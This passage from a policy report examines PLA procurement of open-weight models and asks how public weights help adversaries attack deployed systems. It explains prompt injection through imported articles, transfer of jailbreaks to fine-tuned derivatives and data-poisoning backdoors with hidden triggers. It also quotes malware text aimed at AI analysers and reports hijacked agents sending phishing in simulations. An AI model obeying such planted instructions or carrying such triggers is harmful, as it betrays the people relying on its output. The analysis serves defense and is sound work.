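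How much this matters depends on whether the PLA could have obtained something similar elsewhere, and by the time the ChatBIT paper appeared, it could. China's Baichuan and Alibaba had released open-weight models of about the same size in the second half of 2023. DataExa, a Chinese contractor, was already advertising a military model that year. According to Haver, the company's development platform included Llama, but video of the product showed its intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu. In an October 2024 patent application, a NORINCO research academy also chose ChatGLM as the base for a military intelligence model. On a much more modest scale, *大语言模型在军队信息服务工作中应用探索* (2025), a paper about helping soldiers write official news, used a small version of ChatGLM and a dataset of just over 500 items.

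The argument is weaker for early 2023, when Chinese developers had less to offer and were learning from Llama. One of them, 01.AI, used Llama's architecture for its Yi models. Llama probably saved Chinese researchers time, more likely months than years.

Chinese military researchers also used closed US models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, many of which describe distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters reports that the code was sensitive military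 code, which would mean that the unit sent some of its own secrets to an American company. The unit could have avoided this by running Llama on its own machines to produce the summaries.

### The move to DeepSeek and Qwen

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and of R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025. PLA buyers began asking for them almost immediately. Haver found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defense-industry procurement records by late May 2025, the earliest from February. Some documents contain several references, so the number of projects is smaller, but DeepSeek appeared much more often than ChatGLM or Alibaba's Qwen.

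Later counts show the same trend. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of separate documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that called for such tools and only one that mentioned Qwen. These numbers are small for a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

In 2026 the requests covered more developers. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation that November, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the military notices cited in the investigation. The examples below come from these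 procurement documents and notices.

| Date of notice | Models requested | Purpose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Office network, with local adaptation | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | Cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | "DeepSeek-70B", Qwen-32B | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling | McFaul and Bresnick |
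| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path and image analysis | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building agents on a network without internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |

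IANS also mentions a notice dated July 10 for a cyber range with the same "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions as the one from March 2025. The two may belong to the same project, so they may not be separate evidence.

A procurement notice shows what a military office wanted to buy, which is better evidence of intended use than a research paper, but it doesn't show that the product arrived or worked. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the biggest winners of DeepSeek-related contracts, was banned from military procurement for one year in February 2026 for submitting falsified bidding documents. Even a signed contract may therefore be weak evidence of what the supplier can do.

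The most direct claims of use come from the companies selling the products, as with Defense Llama. TRS, a Chinese data company, lists "multiple defense departments" and two military universities as customers for its open-source intelligence model, which Haver reports was built with DeepSeek's model. In February 2025, NORINCO showed a military support vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and drives itself at 50 kilometers per hour. Reuters could not establish how many of the products described in the documents it reviewed actually existed.

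Cheung and Lau cite complaints by PLA authors about small test samples, unstable response times and overaggressive choices of target. They also cite army researchers who consider R1 too large for small drones and recommend the "more compact" V3. But R1 and V3 both have 671 billion parameters, so either the researchers or the analysts citing them misunderstood the models.

### What remains of Llama's role

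A Chinese military buyer now has little reason to start with Llama. Early users complained that it knew too little Chinese and too little about military affairs. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, also fits Beijing's policy of "algorithmic sovereignty", or less dependence on foreign technology, and contractors can run it on Huawei's chips. The rest of the world has also been moving toward Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, more than any other model family. According to the House committees, by September 2026 NIST had rated a model from Zhipu as the most capable at cyber operations of any open-weight model yet released.

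The PLA may still be seeking Llama-based models under other names. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested "DeepSeek-70B", which is probably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the only model of that size that DeepSeek had released. DeepSeek made that model by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1. If this is the model the laboratory meant, it was requesting one closely related to the models that American contractors use, and it may not have noticed or cared. Counting only the notices that mention Llama would miss cases like this.

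The PLA's preference for Chinese models doesn't affect whether it can study American ones, and some PLA analysts worry about enemies studying Chinese models. Cheung and Lau report fears that an enemy could use the open parts of DeepSeek's technology to manipulate the PLA's systems or extract data from them. Supporters of wide adoption have proposed verifying the models, adding hidden watermarks to trace them, and strengthening login checks.

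## How much does holding the weights help an adversary attack a deployed system?

Suppose an intelligence office runs a document summarizer on an air-gapped network. The summarizer is a privately fine-tuned version of an open-weight model. Every morning, staff carry in twenty foreign articles about one naval port, and the model turns them into a one-page digest. Analysts read the digest and open only the originals that look important. A foreign government writes one of the twenty articles and publishes it in a shipping journal it controls.

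That government can already print lies in its journal, and the analysts presumably discount them. An attack on the model could do more, because text in the journal's article might lead the model to omit information from the other nineteen articles, such as a local newspaper's report that a warship has left port. The analysts would then miss a correct report from an independent source.

The adversary acts once, by publishing the article, and then depends on the office's staff to import it into a network the adversary never accesses. Any help it gets from the weights therefore comes while it is drafting the article.

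### Practicing on a private copy

Without a copy of the model, an adversary trying to manipulate an office's AI-generated digest has to publish an article without testing it first. It never sees the digest, so it can't learn from a failure. With the base weights, it can set up its own summarizer, run a draft alongside nineteen real articles, and revise the draft until the digest comes out the way it wants. This testing happens on the adversary's machines, so it leaves no trace in the office's logs.

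Practice matters most when the adversary can make only a few live attempts. If each article has a probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* articles works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For ten articles, that is about 10% if *p* is 1%, and about 97% if *p* is 30%. These values of *p* are made up, and the formula assumes that the articles succeed or fail independently, which they probably wouldn't. For example, if the office machine-translates everything before the model reads it, that step could make all ten fail.

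No provider can detect an adversary practicing attacks on a private copy of the model. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its closed models that it detected and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

The adversary's copy lacks the office's system prompt, its fine-tuned weights and the day's mix of articles, but attack text can work without being tailored to one situation. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) prepared hidden instructions on office, banking and chat tasks, then tried them on travel-booking tasks they had held back. With the better of their two methods, the instructions worked almost as well on the new tasks as on the original ones against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They never worked on the new tasks against OpenAI's GPT-5.

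### Seeing which changes matter

The weights also let an adversary measure how the model responds to small changes in its input. Inside the model, the input is a list of numbers, *x*, and anyone with the weights can calculate the gradient, *g*, which gives the direction and strength of each number's effect on a chosen output. For a small change δ,

log p(output | *x* + δ) ≈ log p(output | *x*) + *g* · δ

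A single calculation can therefore rank thousands of possible changes without testing each one.

This works well for images, because a pixel can become very slightly brighter, but text is harder. No word is a hundredth of the way from "ship" to "barge", so the smallest possible change is a whole token, and the approximation is often poor for a change that large.

The gradient helped surprisingly little in Hofer and colleagues' tests. When they replaced it with random choices and kept everything else the same, the hidden instructions succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 25% with the gradient. They also tried a method that uses only the target's replies, not the weights. Across the full set of tasks, it succeeded about 45% of the time, compared with 24% for the gradient method, and it took less than half as long to prepare an attack on a single task.

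The weights still matter because the second method needs many replies from the target, and the air-gapped summarizer will never send the adversary any. The adversary can get them only from a copy of the model. For text, then, having the weights seems to help mainly by giving the adversary a model to practice on, and less by letting them see inside it.

### Predicting what the tool will say

An adversary can also use its copy to predict the digest, though it cannot expect to get the exact wording right. If the most likely next token has a 95% chance at every step, the chance that the model picks the most likely token a hundred times in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

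The adversary rarely needs the exact words, though. It wants to know how often the digest will mention the warship, and it can run its copy 1,000 times and count, with a margin of error of about three percentage points at most. The adversary may need repeated runs even if the office turns off the model's random choices. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that GPT-4 gave varying answers with its randomness setting at zero.

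That margin covers only random error. The difference between the adversary's copy and the office's fine-tuned model could cause a much larger error, which more runs would not reduce.

A government could use such forecasts without planting any instructions. If its copy of the model tends to leave out facts that appear late in a long article, its journal could put an awkward announcement there. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would not catch this.

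### Image models built on a public base

All of these advantages shrink if private fine-tuning changes the model enough. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (January 2025) tests this in image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture. The researchers trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public base models, using two image collections of everyday objects and animals, one of pet breeds and one of flowers. In some classifiers they kept the base weights fixed and trained only new final layers, while in others they retrained everything.

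The researchers used each classifier in turn as the target, made tiny changes to test images, and counted how often the target then chose the wrong label. They compared white-box and black-box attacks with grey-box attacks, in which they prepared the images on a stand-in model trained from the same base as the target. They also varied how much the grey-box attacker knew about the target's fine-tuning. Pairing stand-ins with targets gave about 20,000 comparisons.

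The researchers also tried an attack that used only the public base model and no information about the fine-tuning. Across all four image collections and both kinds of fine-tuning, it fooled the targets more often than the black-box attack and nearly as often as the white-box one. It also beat almost all the attacks made through stand-ins, which suggests that guessing the target's fine-tuning incorrectly can make an attack less effective than using the base model alone.

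For an attacker working through stand-in models, the most useful detail to know was whether the target's developer had retrained all the weights or only the final layers. The choice of training images was the next most useful, and the number of final layers was the least. A separate test on one base model compared an attacker who had only the base weights with one who knew the whole fine-tuning recipe and had used it to train a model nearly identical to the target. On average, the attacker with only the base weights did at least as well. Once the base weights are public, keeping the recipe secret may add little protection, at least for image classifiers.

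The base-only attack's advantage over black-box attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because the black-box attacker had only ten queries per image. Such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000, according to the study. Ten is arguably generous for an air-gapped system, however, since an adversary can't query one at all. Retraining all the weights also made attacks through stand-in models much less effective. The study counts any wrong label as a success, which appears to include images that the target would have mislabeled anyway.

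Someone attacking a military image classifier would also often have less control than the researchers, who could set every pixel. A country trying to fool a satellite can repaint a roof, but it can't choose the exact pixel values the camera records.

### Language models built on a public base

Tan and colleagues asked a similar question about language models in December 2025. They fine-tuned eight public chat models on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, programming and grade-school mathematics. They used the original models to prepare jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, and tried them on the fine-tuned versions. Their attacker, like the adversary facing the summarizer, had no contact with the target beforehand.

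Attack inputs prepared with the public base model succeeded against derivatives of Llama-2-13B 62.6% of the time on average, compared with 0% to 25.4% for methods that did not use that base. The Llama-2-13B derivatives were the most resistant of the eight groups. The average success rate was 75.8% for the Llama 3 8B group, whose base belongs to the same generation as the base of Defense Llama, and 89.0% for the group based on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

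The gap between 62.6% and 25.4% has two possible causes, because Tan and colleagues used both the base and a new method. Their other results help separate these causes.

| What the attacker had | Method | Average success on Llama-2-13B derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the base or the derivative | Four earlier methods | 0–25.4% |
| The base weights | Twelve earlier methods | 0–26.2% |
| The base weights | Tan and colleagues' method | 62.6% |
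| The derivative's exact weights | Two earlier methods | 7.0–29.6% |

The earlier methods did about as badly with the base model as other methods did without it. Even with the derivative's exact weights, they fell far short of 62.6%. The base model was therefore not enough without a good way of using it. This is only limited reassurance for a deployer, because attack methods improve and the weights stay public.

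One earlier method shows more clearly what the base itself contributes. Its inputs came from Llama-2-7B and a close relative, and Tan and colleagues tried them on derivatives of all eight bases. The inputs succeeded 40.2% of the time on derivatives of Llama-2-7B, but only 0.6–21.8% of the time on derivatives of the other bases. The rate was lowest for derivatives of Llama-2-13B, so for this method, using a base from the same family but of a different size did not help.

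Tan and colleagues' own method was less sensitive to the choice of base. Inputs prepared on an unrelated model often still succeeded more than 60% of the time, although the correct base usually gave better results. Hiding the base's name would have made these attacks somewhat less successful but would not have stopped them.

The kind of fine-tuning made some difference. With one of the five datasets, success on Llama-2-13B was 62% after ordinary fine-tuning, 66% after LoRA, and 54% after further training on human preferences. Changing the learning rate and the length of training changed the results only slightly. *Snare* (2026) reports a very different result for LoRA: the success rate of attacks prepared on the base model fell to zero on the adapted versions. But those versions appear to have been trained to resist attacks, so the result is better evidence about a defense than about ordinary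 fine-tuning.

### Why one attack works and another fails

An adversary can't tell from an average success rate whether the article it is about to publish will work. If the article fails, the adversary may never know, and the other side can still find the published text.

The similarity between the adversary's model and the deployed one helps predict whether a jailbreak that works on the first will work on the second. Angell and colleagues tested 10,329 jailbreak inputs on 20 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. They also measured how similar the models' internal representations were, by checking whether two models represented the same harmless prompts as close to one another. For every pair of highly similar models, inputs that worked strongly on one tended to work on the other. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion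 parameters. A lightly fine-tuned derivative is probably very similar to its base model, so jailbreaks that work strongly on the base are likely to work on the derivative too.

They also found that an attacker could make a stand-in more like the target by training it on the target's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks prepared on the improved stand-in then worked better on the target. For the intelligence office, this means a leak of a few thousand routine digests could help an adversary even if none contained a secret.

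Yet Angell and colleagues still describe transfer as "highly inconsistent, unpredictable". In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 attack texts for each of four small models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Some texts failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Success depended on the model, the request and the text. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether the same text would work on both.

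Tan and colleagues used only the base model, Llama-2-7B, to predict with about 75% accuracy whether an input would carry over to an unseen derivative. How useful that is depends on the share of inputs that carry over. If only a quarter do, always predicting failure would also be right 75% of the time.

Attacks also tend to transfer better from stronger models to weaker ones than the reverse. Ball and colleagues found that attacks prepared on a Llama model worked better on a more easily jailbroken Qwen model than the other way around. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks found on a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded on an 8-billion-parameter one in 92% of cases within four attempts, while attacks found on weaker models transferred much less well to stronger ones. A large public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), showed the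 same pattern for hidden instructions. A derivative has as many parameters as its base and often similar safety training, so an attack developed on the base is not clearly moving to a stronger or a weaker model.

### Larger models and hijacked actions

Tan and colleagues tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and scored harmful answers. Hofer and colleagues' experiments are closer to the summarizer in one respect, because the attack arrives in material the model reads as it works. In one of their tests, a user asks an agent who else is attending an event, and text hidden in the calendar entry tells the agent to email a stranger. The attack counts as a success only if the agent sends the email.

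The researchers tested hidden instructions that had worked on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. Some of the instructions were meant to work on a single task and others across many.

| Model | Prepared for one task | Prepared for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used for preparation) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
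| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

A model almost sixty times larger than the one used to prepare the instructions still followed about a quarter of them, but models outside the Qwen family almost never did. Belonging to a different family seems to have protected the targets much more than size did, although the closed models may also have had better safety training.

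Hofer and colleagues tested sibling models, not fine-tuned derivatives. Attacks might carry over more easily to a derivative, because it starts from its base model's weights and has the same size. They also used only 20 task combinations and chose instructions that had already worked on Qwen3-4B, which raises the rates, but they ran this test with the weaker of their two methods.

Some attacks needed no preparation. An instruction with no special wording succeeded about 25% of the time in the chat tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, but almost never in the email and travel tasks. An adversary without the weights would therefore have a fair chance of success against some systems.

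### From test scores to a misleading digest

Counting harmful answers is often the wrong way to measure attacks on a defense system. Scale AI trained Defense Llama to answer questions about weapons, so an adversary gains nothing by tricking it into answering them. The adversary in the example wants a digest that looks normal but omits the warship.

Attacking a summarizer this way could be easier than a jailbreak. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a summarizer has to leave most things out, so the attack may not have to overcome a refusal. It could also be harder, because the digest must satisfy analysts who know the subject and may open the originals. The transfer studies described here don't measure this kind of success, so the 62.6% figure is not a forecast of it.

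Military fine-tuning may also change a model more than fine-tuning on the public datasets did. But EdgeRunner 20B probably stayed close to its base, and such derivatives are probably the easiest to attack using the public weights.

The rest of the system makes the outcome even less certain. Machine translation would probably ruin an attack that depends on an exact string of odd characters. An attack written in ordinary sentences has a better chance of surviving, since the translator is supposed to preserve its meaning. The office might also split long articles into pieces, or summarize each article separately before combining the summaries, so the journal's text might never appear in the same input as the newspaper report it was meant to suppress.

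A deployer should probably assume that an adversary who knows the base model can write far more effective attack text than one who has to guess it. The evidence for this is good for attacks that draw harmful answers from small models, moderate for attacks that hijack a model's actions within one model family, and close to nonexistent for attacks that distort intelligence summaries.

### Has a state done this?

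No publicly reported incident shows a state developing an attack with public weights and then using it against another government's deployed model, but several cases include some of these steps.

The nearest case involves Russian hackers and Ukraine. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company ESET found the comment "I want to make nuclear weapon. Help me …" in a malicious script. The comment had no function in the program, but according to ESET, the hackers hoped that an AI system examining the script would react to the phrase and stop its analysis. ESET linked the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that has passed targets on to hackers connected with Russian military intelligence.

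Here a state-aligned group wrote text for the other side's AI to read. But ESET calls it "a very simple attempt at prompt injection", and nobody needs a model's weights to write a sentence that chatbots will refuse. The trick also depends on a refusal, so a model trained to refuse less, like Defense Llama, might be less vulnerable to it. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an earlier malware prototype that told AI models to ignore their previous instructions, which failed against some of the models it was tested on.

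Companies have also used prompt injection on other people's AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts seeking local data and operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse. The company said it would stop. Its purpose was commercial, but a government could put similar prompts on foreign websites that an office's AI agent reads.

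The closest hint that attackers practice privately on downloaded models involves a group called UNC6508. Gizmodo quotes Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) as saying that the group was learning to use "open models locally" and "researching vulnerabilities in AI models themselves". SecurityWeek describes UNC6508 as a China-linked group that had spied on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. Such a group would have the motive and the means to practice on a downloaded model, but the quoted passage does not connect the local use of open models to the vulnerability research or name a deployed system that the group meant to attack.

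Most other reports describe states using AI as a tool. Google found that the Russian group APT28 was using malware that queried a model hosted on Hugging Face for its next commands. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI platforms to analyze stolen information and spread through networks.

In a report covering late 2025, Google said it had not seen advanced hacking groups directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products, according to iAfrica. Google is well placed to notice attacks on its own services, but not on a summarizer inside another country's military network. If an adversary had practiced the attack on its own computers and the office's staff had brought the article into the network themselves, the only evidence might be a slightly odd article and a digest with something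 missing.

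## How do isolation, access limits and verified copies protect a deployment?

An office that wants to run an open-weight model usually downloads the files from Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, or gets them from a contractor who downloaded them there. It then needs to know that the files on its disk are the ones the developer released.

### Getting a genuine copy

In the simplest check, the deployer calculates a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of its copy and compares it with the hash the developer published. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits, and changing even one weight gives a completely different result.

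An intruder who can replace the weights on a website, though, can probably also replace the hash beside them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that July, in which AI agents stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence that they altered any public model. A deployer can avoid relying on the host by getting the hash directly from the developer.

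A digital signature makes this easier. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder at the hosting site can't forge a signature without the private key. The deployer must get the public key from a trustworthy source once and can then use it to check every later release.

Model files in some older formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a program loads them, while safetensors files hold only numbers and labels. Datasets can pose the same risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's servers, so a contractor that downloads training data for fine-tuning needs to check the data as well as the model files.

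Finally, a deployer wants a record of origin listing the base model, the people who altered it and the data they used. Suppliers don't always volunteer this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

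| Check | What a pass proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The copy matches the file behind the published hash | An intruder replaced both |
| Signature | Someone with the developer's key signed this file | A thief has the key |
| Safe format | The weight file contains no code to run | The software that loads the file may have flaws |
| Record of origin | What the supplier says went into the model | The supplier left something out |

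Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer's hash no longer matches. The contractor has to hash and sign the fine-tuned model, and the office then depends on the contractor's honesty and security as well as the developer's.

None of these checks shows that the original training was clean. If a developer unknowingly trained a model on poisoned text, the files would still have the right hash, a valid signature, a safe format and an accurate record of origin.

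### Hidden triggers

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who plants the right pages may be able to give a model a backdoor that a secret phrase triggers.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many pages this might take. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

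The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, a number of web pages that a state could write in an afternoon. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text. A share of 0.1%, for instance, would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

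An adversary would still have to get the poisoned documents into the training data, whereas Souly and colleagues inserted them directly. Developers filter what they collect and may discard odd pages. The largest model in the experiment is also much smaller than Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the biggest models. And gibberish output would do little harm to an intelligence office, because the analysts would notice it at once.

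The researchers also tested subtler behaviors. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when they included a trigger. In both cases, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. A contractor therefore can't weaken the attack by adding clean examples, and a few bad records would be hard to spot in a dataset as large as EdgeRunner AI's.

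Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger. The rate varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain why. Other backdoors have survived fine-tuning and safety training, so a deployer can't count on its own training to remove one.

Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because the test questions don't contain the trigger. If the trigger is five tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^5, or 10^25, possible triggers. A tester who tried a million every second would need about 300 billion years to try them all.

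Searching inside the model is more promising, and public weights help the defender do it. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for traces of triggers in a model's files and internal calculations. Customers of a closed model couldn't run it because they don't have the files. The scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that made a summarizer leave out certain ships would be harder to find if the wording of the summary changed each time. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor.

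Public weights also help the attacker, who can download the finished model and privately test whether the planted trigger phrase works. If it does, the attacker only has to put the phrase in an article that the office will read.

### Models made by a rival state

An office that uses DeepSeek's model has to consider whether DeepSeek itself is an adversary. If it is, a valid signature proves only that the model came from DeepSeek.

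The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US government's main tester of such models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

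According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran copies of the weights locally. Its results are therefore directly relevant to a deployer that does the same. The American models it tested included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the gap between DeepSeek and the American models is probably due more to differences in training than to whether the weights are public.

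These tests can reveal a weakness but not whether it is sabotage, because a model would score the same whether its developer put little effort into making it resist hidden instructions or left the weakness in on purpose. The danger to the office is similar either way, because any hostile government could exploit the flaw. CNAS (2026), a Washington research center, argues more generally that the spread of Chinese models creates openings for Chinese intelligence even if Beijing does nothing.

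CAISI's tests of newer models have focused on capability. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It reported results for ability and cost but none for hijacking or hidden triggers. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered safeguards and security, and called those results mixed. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, would help an agent develop cyberattacks. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, considers the government's testing slow and sporadic. His *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) adds that early results for DeepSeek-R1 stayed inside the government.

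Testers can easily miss behavior that depends on the input. CAISI found heavy censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking's Chinese answers but relatively little in its English, Spanish and Arabic ones. Someone who tested the model only in English would have thought it fairly open, but an intelligence office is especially likely to give it Chinese documents.

Computer code may provide a more serious example. Bot Mutiny reports that independent researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This could be an unintended effect of training a model to treat certain subjects as forbidden, but the security holes would be just as harmful to a contractor whose software contained them as if someone had planted them deliberately.

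### The November 2026 report on American companies

The finding about insecure code comes from the same House investigation that cited the PLA's procurement notices. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) explains that the two committees' Republican chairmen were investigating Chinese models in American consumer platforms, so their evidence on defense is indirect. Bot Mutiny and Smalley (2026), in their news reporting in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, name Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as the chairmen's examples.

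Airbnb uses customized Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day. It runs them on American infrastructure, which keeps customers' messages away from Alibaba but does not protect against flaws in the weights. According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so there was no contract or invoice that could show an outsider what they were using.

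Anysphere's case is the most relevant to defense because a military contractor whose programmers used Cursor could have been writing code with a derivative of a Chinese model without knowing it. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

A renamed copy may also behave differently from the model that CAISI tested. In Bot Mutiny's example, about $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A record of origin should therefore list any changes as well as the base model's name.

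The chairmen compare the spread of these models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The comparison is only partly convincing, because software is cheaper to replace than network equipment, provided the company knows where the software is. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

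In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress already told the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and barred contractors from using it in their defense work, though it allowed some waivers. The House chairmen want to bar Chinese-made models from all federal systems and contract work. Baksh and Friedman (2025), in *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*, describe a bill from the year before with a similar aim. The voluntary AI framework that the White House issued in summer 2026 does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

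Any such ban has to define which models count as Chinese. A ban on DeepSeek's products covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but a ban based only on the base model's origin would not. If another company fine-tuned the model again and sold it under a new name, a buyer would need an accurate record of origin to trace it to DeepSeek.

### What isolation stops

Data can enter or leave an air-gapped system only through people or controlled transfer points. The Pentagon's Impact Levels 6 and 7 indicate how sensitive a network's data is, from secret upward. A classified network can still connect many offices, in which case a system on it is isolated from the internet but not from the network's other users.

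An air gap keeps the foreign government from remotely querying the intelligence office's summarizer, collecting its answers or altering its weights.

Isolation also limits the harm from a successful attack. In NIST's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. On an air-gapped network, an agent couldn't download anything from the internet or send a password to a foreign server, but it could still email malicious files to other users on the same network.

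Hugging Face used a private setup for a similar reason while investigating its own break-in. It first tried to analyze the attack with closed commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. So it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent elsewhere. The logs included text that the attackers' agents had produced. Hugging Face doesn't report any trouble, but running the model privately would not have protected it from any instructions hidden in that text.

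### What gets past an air gap

People still bring documents into an isolated system, because an intelligence office needs outside information to do its work. The emails, websites and code that CAISI lists as carriers of hidden instructions can get in without a live connection. The shipping journal article works the same way whether staff download it or carry it in on a disk, and so would a trigger phrase inside it.

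Disks can carry ordinary malware too. In 2008, a flash drive inserted into a US military laptop in the Middle East spread malware to classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon responded by banning such drives for more than a year. Scanning files at a transfer point is better than a ban, but virus scanners look for dangerous code and are unlikely to detect a harmful instruction to the model written in English.

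A disloyal analyst with an ordinary account is already inside the air gap, and can question the model, see its replies and refine an attack, as a foreign government would like to do. The analyst could also photograph routine digests and pass them to an outsider who wants to build a better stand-in for the deployed system.

When a developer publishes a corrected model, adversaries can compare its weights with the old ones the same day and get a hint about what was wrong. Meanwhile, the office may need weeks to get the new version through the transfer point, check it, fine-tune it again and test the result.

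Faster updates also add risk, since each update is another chance to bring in a bad file. The deployer should repeat the hash and signature checks every time, which is tedious and probably the step a busy contractor is most tempted to skip.

### Limiting users, documents and weights

A deployer can reduce the danger from insiders by giving fewer people access to the model and recording what they ask. Those records matter more for an air-gapped system than for a public chatbot, which gets thousands of unusual questions a day from strangers. In an office of thirty analysts, one person who submits the same article two hundred times with small changes ought to stand out.

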